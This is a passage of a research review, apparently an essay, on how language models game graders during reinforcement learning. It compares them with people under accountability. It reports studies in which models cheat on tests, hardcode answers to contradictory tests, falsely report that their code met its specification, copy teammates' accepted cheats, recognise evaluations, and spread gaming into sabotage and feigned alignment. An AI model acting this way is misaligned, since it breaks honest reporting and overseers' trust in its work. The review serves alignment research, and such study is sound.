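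Gaming also jumped when Thaman linked five or more steps into a chain. The fifth step is the first where the model can't check whether its honest work is good enough, because the grader uses data that the model never sees.

Puzzles give a similar result. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file containing the solution, in three games. They then made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. Most of the five models gamed more as the difficulty rose. Each model made only ten attempts at each level of each game, so the rates are rough estimates. But a program recorded every use of a planted shortcut, which is more reliable than asking another model to look for cheating.

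If developers keep replacing problems that a model has mastered with ones it mostly fails, the model will rarely earn reward honestly, however capable it becomes. Gaming may therefore stay attractive throughout training.

### Larger and more capable models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained four sizes of the same model to answer questions about images and found that larger models gamed less, though we might expect them to be better at finding flaws. The models were supposed to refuse risky requests and answer the rest, but one of the rewards depended only on the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. After RL with this reward, a separate judge classed 42.6% of responses from the smallest model (2 billion weights) as gaming, and 18.3% from the largest (32 billion). With a reward that also checked for words from a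 reference answer, the rates were 25.5% and 11.9%.

Increasing model size only partly reduced gaming. With the first reward, the judge still rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses as worse than those from before RL. The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a more extreme test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for everything else. With RLOO, the algorithm that raised the reward fastest, about two thirds of responses counted as gaming at all three model sizes tested. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67% at 2 billion weights to about 46% at 8 billion.

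These models and the judge all belong to one family, so the judge may share some of the models' blind spots. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, the exploit appeared at every size.

Comparisons between commercial models are no clearer. Rogero lists four:

- The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally gamed more, except for OpenAI's GPT models.
- *ImpossibleBench* found the same, except for Claude models.
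- *SpecBench* found less gaming in more capable models.
- METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way.

Thaman's results show how little we can learn about gaming from capability alone. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both completed about 88% of the jobs, but Opus never gamed and o3 did so in more than one run in ten. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on a wider set of games. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between how often a model won honestly and how often it gamed, which falls to about 0.1 without the weakest model.

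Capability may affect how models game more than how often they do it. Rogero finds clearer evidence that gaming becomes more sophisticated than that it becomes more frequent. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encoded answers online and decoded them. Different training can also lead to different tricks. In Bhaskar, Ye and Chen's *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), models that answered directly exploited the grader with surface features such as bullet lists, while models that reasoned first used subtler tricks such as engagement bait. A study that counts only familiar tricks could therefore report less gaming when a model has merely switched to new ones.

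### Thinking longer and having more at stake

Letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers is one way to apply pressure without changing its weights. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way gamed more overall with high reasoning effort than with low. But for three of them the margins of error overlapped, and every model gamed less in at least one of the eight test settings. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other reasoning level. Longer reasoning gives a model more time both to find a trick and to notice that its users wouldn't want it.

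Raising the stakes had even less effect. Roth and colleagues told some models they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and told others their existence depended on winning. Claude and Gemini gamed less when the stakes were higher. The honesty experiments had a similar result, but they raised the stakes with money, which isn't the same as a threat in a prompt.

Experience within a session mattered more. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this behavior "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that a model that has found the solution file knows where to look next time, much as a salesperson who has learned to time one deal can time the next.

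### When more pressure means more gaming

Gaming is likely to grow with training if the grader has a flaw the model can find, and if exploiting it scores higher than the honest work the model can do. That advantage can grow or shrink during training. A model has less to gain from gaming as it learns to solve its problems, but if it has learned all it can honestly and still isn't getting full marks, it can raise its score only by gaming.

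A model may learn a trick that scores no higher than honest work, because it can find the trick first and never discover honest work that scores as well. Other parts of training can teach a model to avoid shortcuts, even when they score higher. Developers can also fix the flaw that a trick exploits. When Thaman protected the grading files and checked intermediate steps more strictly, gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and the models completed almost as many jobs as before.

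This makes the premise "more pressure, more gaming" too broad. It also suggests that the same amount of training could have different effects under the two ways of scoring a central-bank forecast. If the reward is accuracy over thousands of settled questions, and the model can't choose which ones to answer, the best strategy is to report good probabilities. More training should then mostly improve the forecasts, at least until the model starts learning quirks of that set of questions.

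If training rewards the written explanation, the model may run out of honest ways to improve sooner. For example, the evidence available in March supports a limited amount of good analysis of what a central bank will do in June, but the model can always make its explanation look a little more thorough.

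## Do models respond to being judged as people do?

Gaming a grader out of habit can produce the same text as deliberately trying to please the grader. A forecaster who pads an explanation usually has a reviewer in mind, but a trained model may pad one without any reasoning about its grader.

Accountability experiments on people can detect only gaming that depends on what they expect from an audience, so we may learn little from these experiments about a model that games by habit.

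### Habits and plans

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we shouldn't assume a trained model wants reward, or even represents it. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights, whether or not the model ever observes the reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) cites Turner's example of an AI system with a rule for grabbing trash that appears near the center of its view. Such a system could get plenty of reward without having any concept of reward.

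Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking. If a model sometimes infers what its grader will reward and scores higher as a result, training will reinforce making such inferences. A language model is also better placed to start doing this than a trash-collecting robot, because its pretraining data probably includes a good deal about graders and training. But researchers have to test whether a particular model becomes a reward-seeker.

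The two routes to gaming, habit and reward-seeking, have different consequences. Suppose training has rewarded a model for citing past frequencies in its forecasts, and the developer then switches to a grader that penalizes those citations. A model with a habit keeps citing them until further training removes the habit. A reward-seeker stops as soon as it learns about the new grader. If the developer announces an audit, the habit will still show, but the reward-seeker may leave the citations out for as long as it thinks the audit lasts.

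Reward-seeking may also be harder to train away. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward-seeker who correctly predicts the grader gets the same high scores as a model that wants what its developers want, so training has nothing to penalize. When the developer catches and penalizes misbehavior, the model may learn only what the grader rewards in that setting.

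People can also game in both ways, because years in a job create habits. But the accountability experiments should apply best to reward-seeking models.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking much as psychologists measured the effect of a known audience. They gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved.

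The researchers trained each copy of the model on invented documents that implied the grader had certain preferences. These were written like the ordinary text a model sees in pretraining. The researchers could have put the preferences in the prompt instead, but some of the beliefs they wanted to create were quite implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on one way of writing loops. A model told this in a prompt might not believe it, or might recognize it as a test.

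The most striking results came from checkpoints (intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3, which had RL training to improve their capabilities but no safety training. In one test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set implied the reverse.

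| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that sided with OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, because the leadership preferred honesty in the first case. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

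Before it saw any of these documents, the later checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. Perhaps it already assumed this about its grader. The earlier checkpoint's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it break its promise much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both checkpoints more honest, regardless of who the documents said preferred honesty.

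A similar trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents concerned harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As RL went on, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little. This control suggests that RL made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just more willing to believe documents.

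The later checkpoint resembles the accountable raters who gave higher ratings after hearing that earlier ones had been too low. But reward-seeking doesn't always produce bad behavior. When the checkpoint believed that the grader valued honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. Similarly, Tetlock found that people's thinking is more likely to improve when their audience cares about accuracy.

Models that habitually game tests may come to seek reward. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Reversing what the model believed about the grader shifted its behavior in the grader's favor by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

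The o3 results come from unfinished versions of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post from December, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL. The effect didn't appear. Olmo's RL may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but the result is a good reason not to assume that RL automatically produces reward-seeking.

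*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of the 32-billion-weight Olmo model that differ only in about three extra weeks of RL. The version with more RL wrote roughly twice as often that it might be undergoing an evaluation. Earlier stages of training had both raised and lowered this tendency. So a model can become more likely to recognize a test without becoming measurably more inclined to please the grader, although the two comparisons may not have used exactly the same versions of Olmo.

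A model can also notice that it is being judged but be wrong about what the judge wants. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognizes a safety test but concludes that it must follow every instruction to pass, including the dangerous ones it should refuse. People can misread an audience too, as those who gave weight to irrelevant facts may have done.

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it is thinking about a grader. On separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written mention of a grader. Other models have recognized the contrast between user and grader as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 did so and then submitted the code the user would prefer.

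### Why varied training might matter

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, varied training favors reward-seeking. Similarly, a student with one teacher can do well by learning that teacher's favorite phrases, but if the student has fifty teachers, learning to work out what any teacher wants may work better.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model trains on K kinds of task, each with a trick that works only on that kind. At the start, the model uses the right trick in 10% of its responses. In 0.1% of its responses to any kind of task, it instead works out what the grader wants and does that. Both approaches earn the same reward.

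Under the plain policy gradient, which pushes common responses harder, one round of training on every kind of task gives total pushes in these proportions:

- each trick: 0.1
- working out what the grader wants: 0.001 × K

Each trick gets one push per round, while the general strategy of working out what the grader wants gets a push one hundredth as strong from every kind of task. With 10 kinds of task, each trick gets ten times as strong a push as the general strategy. With 100 the pushes are equal, and with 1,000 the general strategy gets ten times as strong a push as any single trick.

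If the model initially thinks about graders a tenth as often, it takes ten times as many kinds of task for the pushes to be equal. The points where they are equal form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* finds a nearly straight boundary of this kind in its own model.

The calculation assumes that learning to work out what the grader rewards on one task carries over completely to the others. It might carry over only partly, since working out what a test suite checks is different from working out what a human reader likes. Another problem, raised in a comment on *Physics of RL*, is that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore reinforce honest general skills along with reward-seeking. The two conflict only where the grader rewards something other than good work.

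Apollo Research's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, leads to the related prediction that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. A fixed computing budget strengthens the effect because each extra kind of task leaves less training for the others, so the model has fewer chances to perfect specialized tricks. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on real training runs, but those tests don't show whether variety caused the change in o3.

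Variety can create reward-seeking only in a model that sometimes thinks about graders, and language models do. Højmark and colleagues cite early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

Other motives besides reward-seeking could spread this way. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, training could favor reward-seeking and a family of related motives about equally, though it is far from certain that any of them will arise. For example, a model might try to score well because it cares about remaining in use. It could get the same scores in training as a model that cares about the scores themselves.

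### Obeying an order to cheat

Unlike the studies above, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) put people and models in the same situation. Köbis and colleagues gave human and machine agents the same instructions to cheat on someone else's behalf, for instance by reporting a better die roll than the real one. The machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding rules against cheating usually reduced the machines' compliance but didn't eliminate it.

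The comparison is useful, but it measures obedience rather than the gaming of a score. A person who asks for a false report and receives one gets what they asked for, whereas an agent that games a score produces something its evaluator wouldn't want. Obedience can even reduce gaming, since a very obedient model will lie when told to but should also stop exploiting a flawed test when told to stop.

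### Telling an agent about an auditor

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested how coding agents respond when they learn that a person will check their work. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program had to recognize palindromes while ignoring punctuation and capitalization, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama."

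Agents were instructed to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and were told that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An honest agent would therefore have to fail a test. Ozer and Nti counted an attempt as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote a program that passed the contradictory test. In half of the attempts, the agent also read that a human auditor would review every file change it made.

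Across the five models in the planned experiment, mentioning the auditor lowered the odds of cheating by an estimated 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.35 to 1.02). The result wasn't statistically significant, even before Ozer and Nti corrected for testing several hypotheses. They added Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 after seeing these results, so the figures for those two models are exploratory.

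| Model | Cheated, no auditor mentioned | Cheated, auditor mentioned | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | No cases |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | No cases |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

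A single average hides most of this variation. The two Claude models didn't cheat in any of their 240 attempts, so an audit notice couldn't improve their behavior. Gemini cheated in all 120 of its attempts, with or without the notice. The notice clearly reduced Kimi's cheating, from 57 of 60 attempts to 26 of 60, and had a smaller effect on GPT-5.6. It hardly affected DeepSeek or Qwen.

Kimi was also the most open about what it had done, usually telling the user about the contradiction and asking for someone to correct the test. Gemini never explained the contradiction clearly, and 64 of its 120 reports stated or implied that its program followed the specification.

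The models' answers about shortcuts were a poor guide to their behavior. In an earlier part of the study, Ozer and Nti described workplace dilemmas and asked the models what they would do. GPT-5.6 refused the shortcut in all 200 answers. When asked to imagine having human impulses, it gave moral reasons in 88 of 100 refusals and never mentioned the risk of being caught. Yet in the coding tasks it cheated 86% of the time overall, and less often when it had information about the auditor.

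A sentence about an auditor may not affect a model the way it would affect a person. Ozer and Nti asked models to choose between small sums of money now and larger sums later, and measured how steeply they discounted the later sums. A sentence about being under pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when the model had already answered once. Ozer and Nti think models take a repeated question as a request for a different answer. Mentioning an auditor could likewise hint at what the user wants, whether or not the model expects anyone to check.

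The most effective change was to the agents' instructions and involved no checking. Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, and no agent cheated in 280 further attempts. The two Claude models made 80 of these attempts and wouldn't have cheated anyway, but the other 200 came from models that had cheated most of the time.

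This suggests that much of the cheating came from doubt about what the user wanted. An agent that reads "the task is accepted when all tests pass" could reasonably conclude that passing the tests matters more than following the specification. Confusion can't explain all of it, though. In their reasoning, the agents recognized the contradiction in 97% of the cheating attempts and described their own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34%. A merely confused agent would also have had no reason to hide the contradiction from the user.

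### Learning what gets accepted

People often learn what an evaluator really cares about by watching what happens to their colleagues. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same, in 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. The tasks again contained a faulty test that an agent could pass only by breaking a rule. Most of the team experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

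When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

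Ozer and Nti gave all their agents a similar sentence, which may partly explain why so many cheated. Vaid's result is also a fairly close parallel to the experiments on known audiences, because in both cases a brief statement about what the evaluator accepts was enough to change what many participants did.

Seeing a successful cheat had an even larger effect. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

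An accepted cheat gives an agent both a method and permission to use it. To separate the two, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Agents copied it much less often if the record marked it as rejected or omitted its status. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

But the method matters too, since 68% is still a lot of copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Publicly rejecting a trick can teach it to agents who hadn't thought of it. The same could happen in a sales office, where staff might first learn of a loophole from a warning about it.

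Honest agents also had some influence. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no one warned against it. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating after one warning.

Vaid's agents picked up the trick without any change to their weights, so training didn't select for it. The cheating also faded quickly. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% on the first problem, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

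A person who learns a trick at work remembers it after the conversation ends. Models could keep such tricks too if developers trained new versions on work that teams of agents produced, since the accepted cheats would be among the examples. We probably can't learn from Vaid's experiments how often such cheating would start on its own, because in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat.

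The experiments draw on research showing that people break rules more often after seeing others do so. Some models responded to signs of approval in the same direction as people, but the experiments had no human participants, so we can't say which group responded more.

### A direct test

A direct test would give people and models the same task, the same flaw in the score and the same information about the judge. In the central-bank example, both would write explanations of their forecasts for a reviewer. Half of the people and half of the models would learn that the reviewer values past frequencies. The rest would learn that the reviewer finds them misleading and prefers disagreements among experts. If 70% of explanations relied on past frequencies in the first condition and 30% in the second, the reviewer's tastes would have made a difference of 40 percentage points. Researchers could compare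 this difference between people and models.

Detecting a difference of 10 points reliably would take nearly 400 independent pages for each version of the reviewer. Getting that many is easy with a model but expensive with people, especially because several pages by one forecaster aren't independent.

Adjusting to a reader isn't necessarily gaming, since good writers do it all the time. The researchers would also need to know whether the evidence cited in the explanation influenced the forecast. To test this, they could change the past frequency in the source material for some participants without telling them. If the forecast stayed the same but the explanation gave the new frequency as its main reason, the explanation would be there to impress the reviewer rather than to report what produced the forecast.

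Some participants should face a reviewer whose tastes they don't know, because people tended to think more carefully in that situation. The auditor in Ozer and Nti's experiment comes closest, but the notice didn't say what the auditor would look for, and the tasks had no honest way to pass. It would help to tell other participants about the reviewer only after they have committed to a forecast. People in that position mostly defended what they had already decided. A model might do the same, or it might revise its forecast more readily.

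People and models need equally clear rules. In Ozer and Nti's study, a short instruction about priorities eliminated the behavior they were measuring, so a small difference in how the rules are worded for each group could easily be mistaken for a difference between people and models. Researchers should also check whether participants believe what they are told about the reviewer. For models, researchers could give this information in a prompt in some runs and through training documents in others, to see whether the result depends on the method.

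To see the effect of training, the researchers would need to repeat the test over time. They could train a model with RL, using a reward based on the reviewer's scores, and test it before training, at several points during it and at the end. People could practice for a few hundred scored pages, with pay that depended on the score. The experiment should include several model families, because on the coding tasks, testing only Claude Opus 5.5 would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only Gemini 3.6 Flash.

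The final session could test whether participants pad their explanations out of habit or to please the reviewer. Researchers would tell everyone, truthfully, that nobody will score these last pages and that the results will have no consequences. Padding meant only for the reviewer should then mostly disappear, so any that remained would probably be habit. The test would also cover what *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* calls instrumental reward-seeking, where a model pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. But it would work only if the model believed that nobody was watching, and models are getting harder to convince as they become more suspicious of tests.

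## Do trained models have anything like conscience or professional pride?

In the die-rolling experiments, people gave up most of the money they could have gained by lying, even though nobody could check their rolls. If nothing similar holds trained models back, they should game more than people even under equal pressure. A model could have such a restraint without having feelings, but it would need a tendency to work honestly that doesn't depend on the reward and that survives training in which gaming scores higher.

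### Wanting others' approval

Byrnes argues that much human cooperation depends on an inner reward for approval. Most people enjoy the thought that others approve of them and dislike the thought of disapproval, even when they are alone. A perfectly calculating person would seek approval only when it was useful, but real people often fail to think that far ahead, so they do better if they want approval for its own sake. Byrnes compares this to pain, because people who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries even though they know the consequences.

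Byrnes thinks this reward affects what people want more than how capable they are. Sociopaths seem to have very little of it, and a capable AI system might have none.

A forecaster with a conscience or professional pride may feel embarrassed about padding a page even if the reviewer never notices. That embarrassment is a penalty separate from the score, and a grader that checks only the finished page doesn't impose it on a model.

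In the essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers a future AI system that learns somewhat as a brain does. One process learns how the world works, while another keeps adjusting the system's desires to match the reward more closely. If the reward has flaws, the desires come to fit those too. For example, a system that gets its reward from human feedback might end up threatening people to get better feedback.

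People also learn from rewards, so Byrnes has to explain why most of them don't learn that secret cruelty can benefit them. He imagines a secret offer of a bubble tea in exchange for destroying a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse because thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. On this account, people learn to recognize suffering while others are present, and this learning pauses when they are alone, so they don't unlearn their compassion in private. Learning doesn't pause this way in a system whose reward depends only on visible behavior, so each time it breaks a rule unnoticed and is rewarded, it learns to break rules when nobody can see.

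This is a hypothesis about the brain, and human restraint can weaken, as it did among some of the Chicago teachers. Byrnes is also not describing today's language models, which got many of their abilities by imitating people and may have picked up some human restraint the same way.

### A character before the job begins

A model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before RL on tasks starts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which models resisted later training and drifted back toward tendencies they had learned from that writing. That resistance could preserve honesty, but it could also preserve bad habits, since people write about cheats as well as honest workers.

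Many developers then write a document, often called a constitution, that describes how the model should behave, and train the model by rewarding or demonstrating behavior that fits it. This character training probably gives a model the closest thing it has to an intrinsic motive, because it encourages honest work before any task reward depends on it.

It also seems to go deeper than playing a role. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained models to adopt particular personas and then used prompts designed to make them break character. The trained models kept their personas better than models given only a description in the prompt. Anthropic found that models behaved better in simulated agent tasks if they first trained on documents explaining how they should behave and why. This helped whether the later training used 1,250 examples of good behavior or 80,000.

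RL can also build character. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. Their model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of gaming. Rewarding these traits only in conversations about health also improved behavior on other subjects. But a reward-seeking model could also have improved if it recognized the tests, so the scores don't prove that the model would be honest when it thought nobody was grading it.

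### Does the character last?

People's honesty held up over repeated die rolls, but whether a model's character lasts seems to depend on what the later training rewards.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, one on documents about AI systems behaving badly, and one on neither. All three then learned to reason through RL on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. On questions resembling the documents, the first version still behaved best and the second worst, but on agent tasks their average scores didn't differ significantly. Although the effect of the documents had mostly disappeared, the models behaved better on nearly all the chat tests as RL went on, which suggests that ordinary task rewards don't necessarily make a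 model behave worse.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to undo good behavior by training models on bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the score fell by 0.08 for a model that had gone through their RL and by 0.36 for a model with no RL. They caution that any large amount of RL might make behavior harder to undo, whether or not it rewards good traits.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens to a model's trained character when a reward conflicts with it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to follow a constitution with five rules. Three required it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two required it to prefer America and certain cheeses, and the researchers used these preferences to track how much of the character survived.

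They then trained the models with RL on coding tasks that could be gamed. The model without character training went from a 3% rate of gaming on one set of impossible problems to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to game. Rewarding them for following the constitution in about a quarter of this training didn't help, perhaps because that part used single questions rather than long coding tasks.

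But on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how many grateful phrases it contained, the character-trained models gamed the scoring about half as often as the original model after the same RL. The cheese preference mostly survived the later training, while the preference for America often weakened even when that training didn't work against it.

In a second experiment, training rewarded models for answering dangerous requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests and the original model to 82%. After 120 steps, there was little difference. We would expect roughly this result if character training just made harmful answers rarer at the start. The rule against harm may not have caused the delay, though, because character training without that rule delayed the change about as long.

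The character-trained models also produced more excuses. An argument that the model's rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", came before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's. People also narrow a rule when they want to break it. A forecaster who glanced at an article's headline might decide that the article "informed" the forecast. It made little difference whether the constitution gave reasons for its rules.

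All of this comes from one small model, and each version of the constitution went through character training only once. A larger model with more extensive character training might hold out longer. Brennan and colleagues show why in a model of an agent that follows a rule about as often as its past experience has rewarded doing so. In an example with invented numbers, if 99 of the agent's 100 experiences rewarded following the rule, it would follow the rule about 99% of the time.

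| Experiences that rewarded the rule | Experiences that rewarded breaking it | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 99 | 11 | 90% |
| 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 990 | 10 | 99% |
| 990 | 110 | 90% |
| 990 | 990 | 50% |

With ten times as much good experience, it takes ten times as much bad experience to undo the habit. But the agent breaks the rule in one case out of ten long before it breaks it in half of cases. If it remembers only its last 100 experiences, about 50 bad ones are enough to make it break the rule half the time, however many good ones came earlier. Large language models don't keep counts like this, so this simple model can suggest what researchers should test but doesn't predict how language models will behave.

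### When gaming spreads

A model that learns to game one kind of task may also start misbehaving elsewhere. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They showed a model ways to cheat on coding tests, in its prompt or in earlier training documents, then trained it with RL on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims, none of which the coding tasks had rewarded.

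Later safety training on conversations appeared to fix this. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that the improvement was largely limited to conversations. On some tests where the model acted as an agent, up to 70% of the misconduct remained.

One explanation is that models have learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behavior. When training rewards cheating, it may strengthen other traits of a character who would cheat, as well as the trick that earned the reward.

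Other researchers have repeated parts of the experiment with open models, with mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Most of their misconduct tests put the model in invented situations, such as a job at a trading firm where it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct rose as the model learned to game the coding problems. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to game, or when the researchers removed the flaws from the problems. Rewarded gaming, rather than RL itself, seems to have caused the misconduct to spread beyond coding.

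Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models often learned to reward hack, but their other misconduct was inconsistent. One model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of cases on the other three tests.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no spread from gaming tasks to other misconduct. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned to game a wide range of coding tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but both models' scores on tests of sabotage and similar misconduct stayed near zero. The researchers also told one model during training that gaming was completely unacceptable, hoping that its disobedience would spread. Gaming dropped briefly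 and then recovered, and other behavior did not change.

Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a bad character. The models had to discover the tricks themselves, whereas MacDiarmid's had read about them beforehand, which may link cheating to a wider character. Narrow training can still change the wider behavior of Yudelson and Ivanov's models, since both become broadly misaligned when trained on examples of insecure code.

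In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that RL can also spread gaming itself beyond the kind of task where a model learned it. A forecasting model that learns to pad could likewise cut corners in other work without becoming malicious.

### Permission to cheat

In 2025, Tan et al. and Wichers et al. introduced inoculation prompting, which can stop bad behavior in training from spreading. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the bad behavior, then remove the instruction when people use the model.

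Jose and Stastny, for example, told their model that gaming counted as "aligned behavior in this case". It still learned to game, but its misconduct scores were close to those of models that hadn't learned to game. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that inoculation reduced the spread by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has used it in training Claude. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, but their test used only one run per instruction.

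The method may work because training strengthens whatever makes a rewarded response more likely. If a model is rewarded for padding a forecast without permission, training could make it more willing to deceive readers in general, since that would make the padding more likely. If the model is told to pad the forecast, it can do so by following instructions, so training is less likely to change its general honesty.

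The model can also learn to connect the bad behavior with the instruction, so that the behavior disappears when the instruction is removed. This is less reassuring, because something similar to the instruction might bring the behavior back. Dubiński and colleagues showed this by training GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona when a question used a certain format. They inoculated it with an instruction about adopting unexpected characters. Without the instruction, the inoculated models in most runs almost never claimed to be Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. With the instruction restored, the inoculated models did so almost every time. In some runs, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back.

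*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain such odd triggers. Prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when the internal state they produce in the network is closer to the one the original instruction produced. Similar wording is a weaker predictor. A variant that first teaches the model a made-up word has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating an instruction that contained the word often still brought out the bad behavior.

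Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on fixed sets of examples instead of using RL, which may have made the problem worse. Inoculated GPT-4.1 misbehaved in 21.6% of answers to the original instruction after training on another model's responses, but in 11.6% after training on its own, as models do in RL. Including the reasoning behind each response also helped.

Training a model beforehand to approve of gaming doesn't seem to work as well. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented gaming as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then defended gaming in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to game through RL, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't seen the documents.

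### Is this crowding out?

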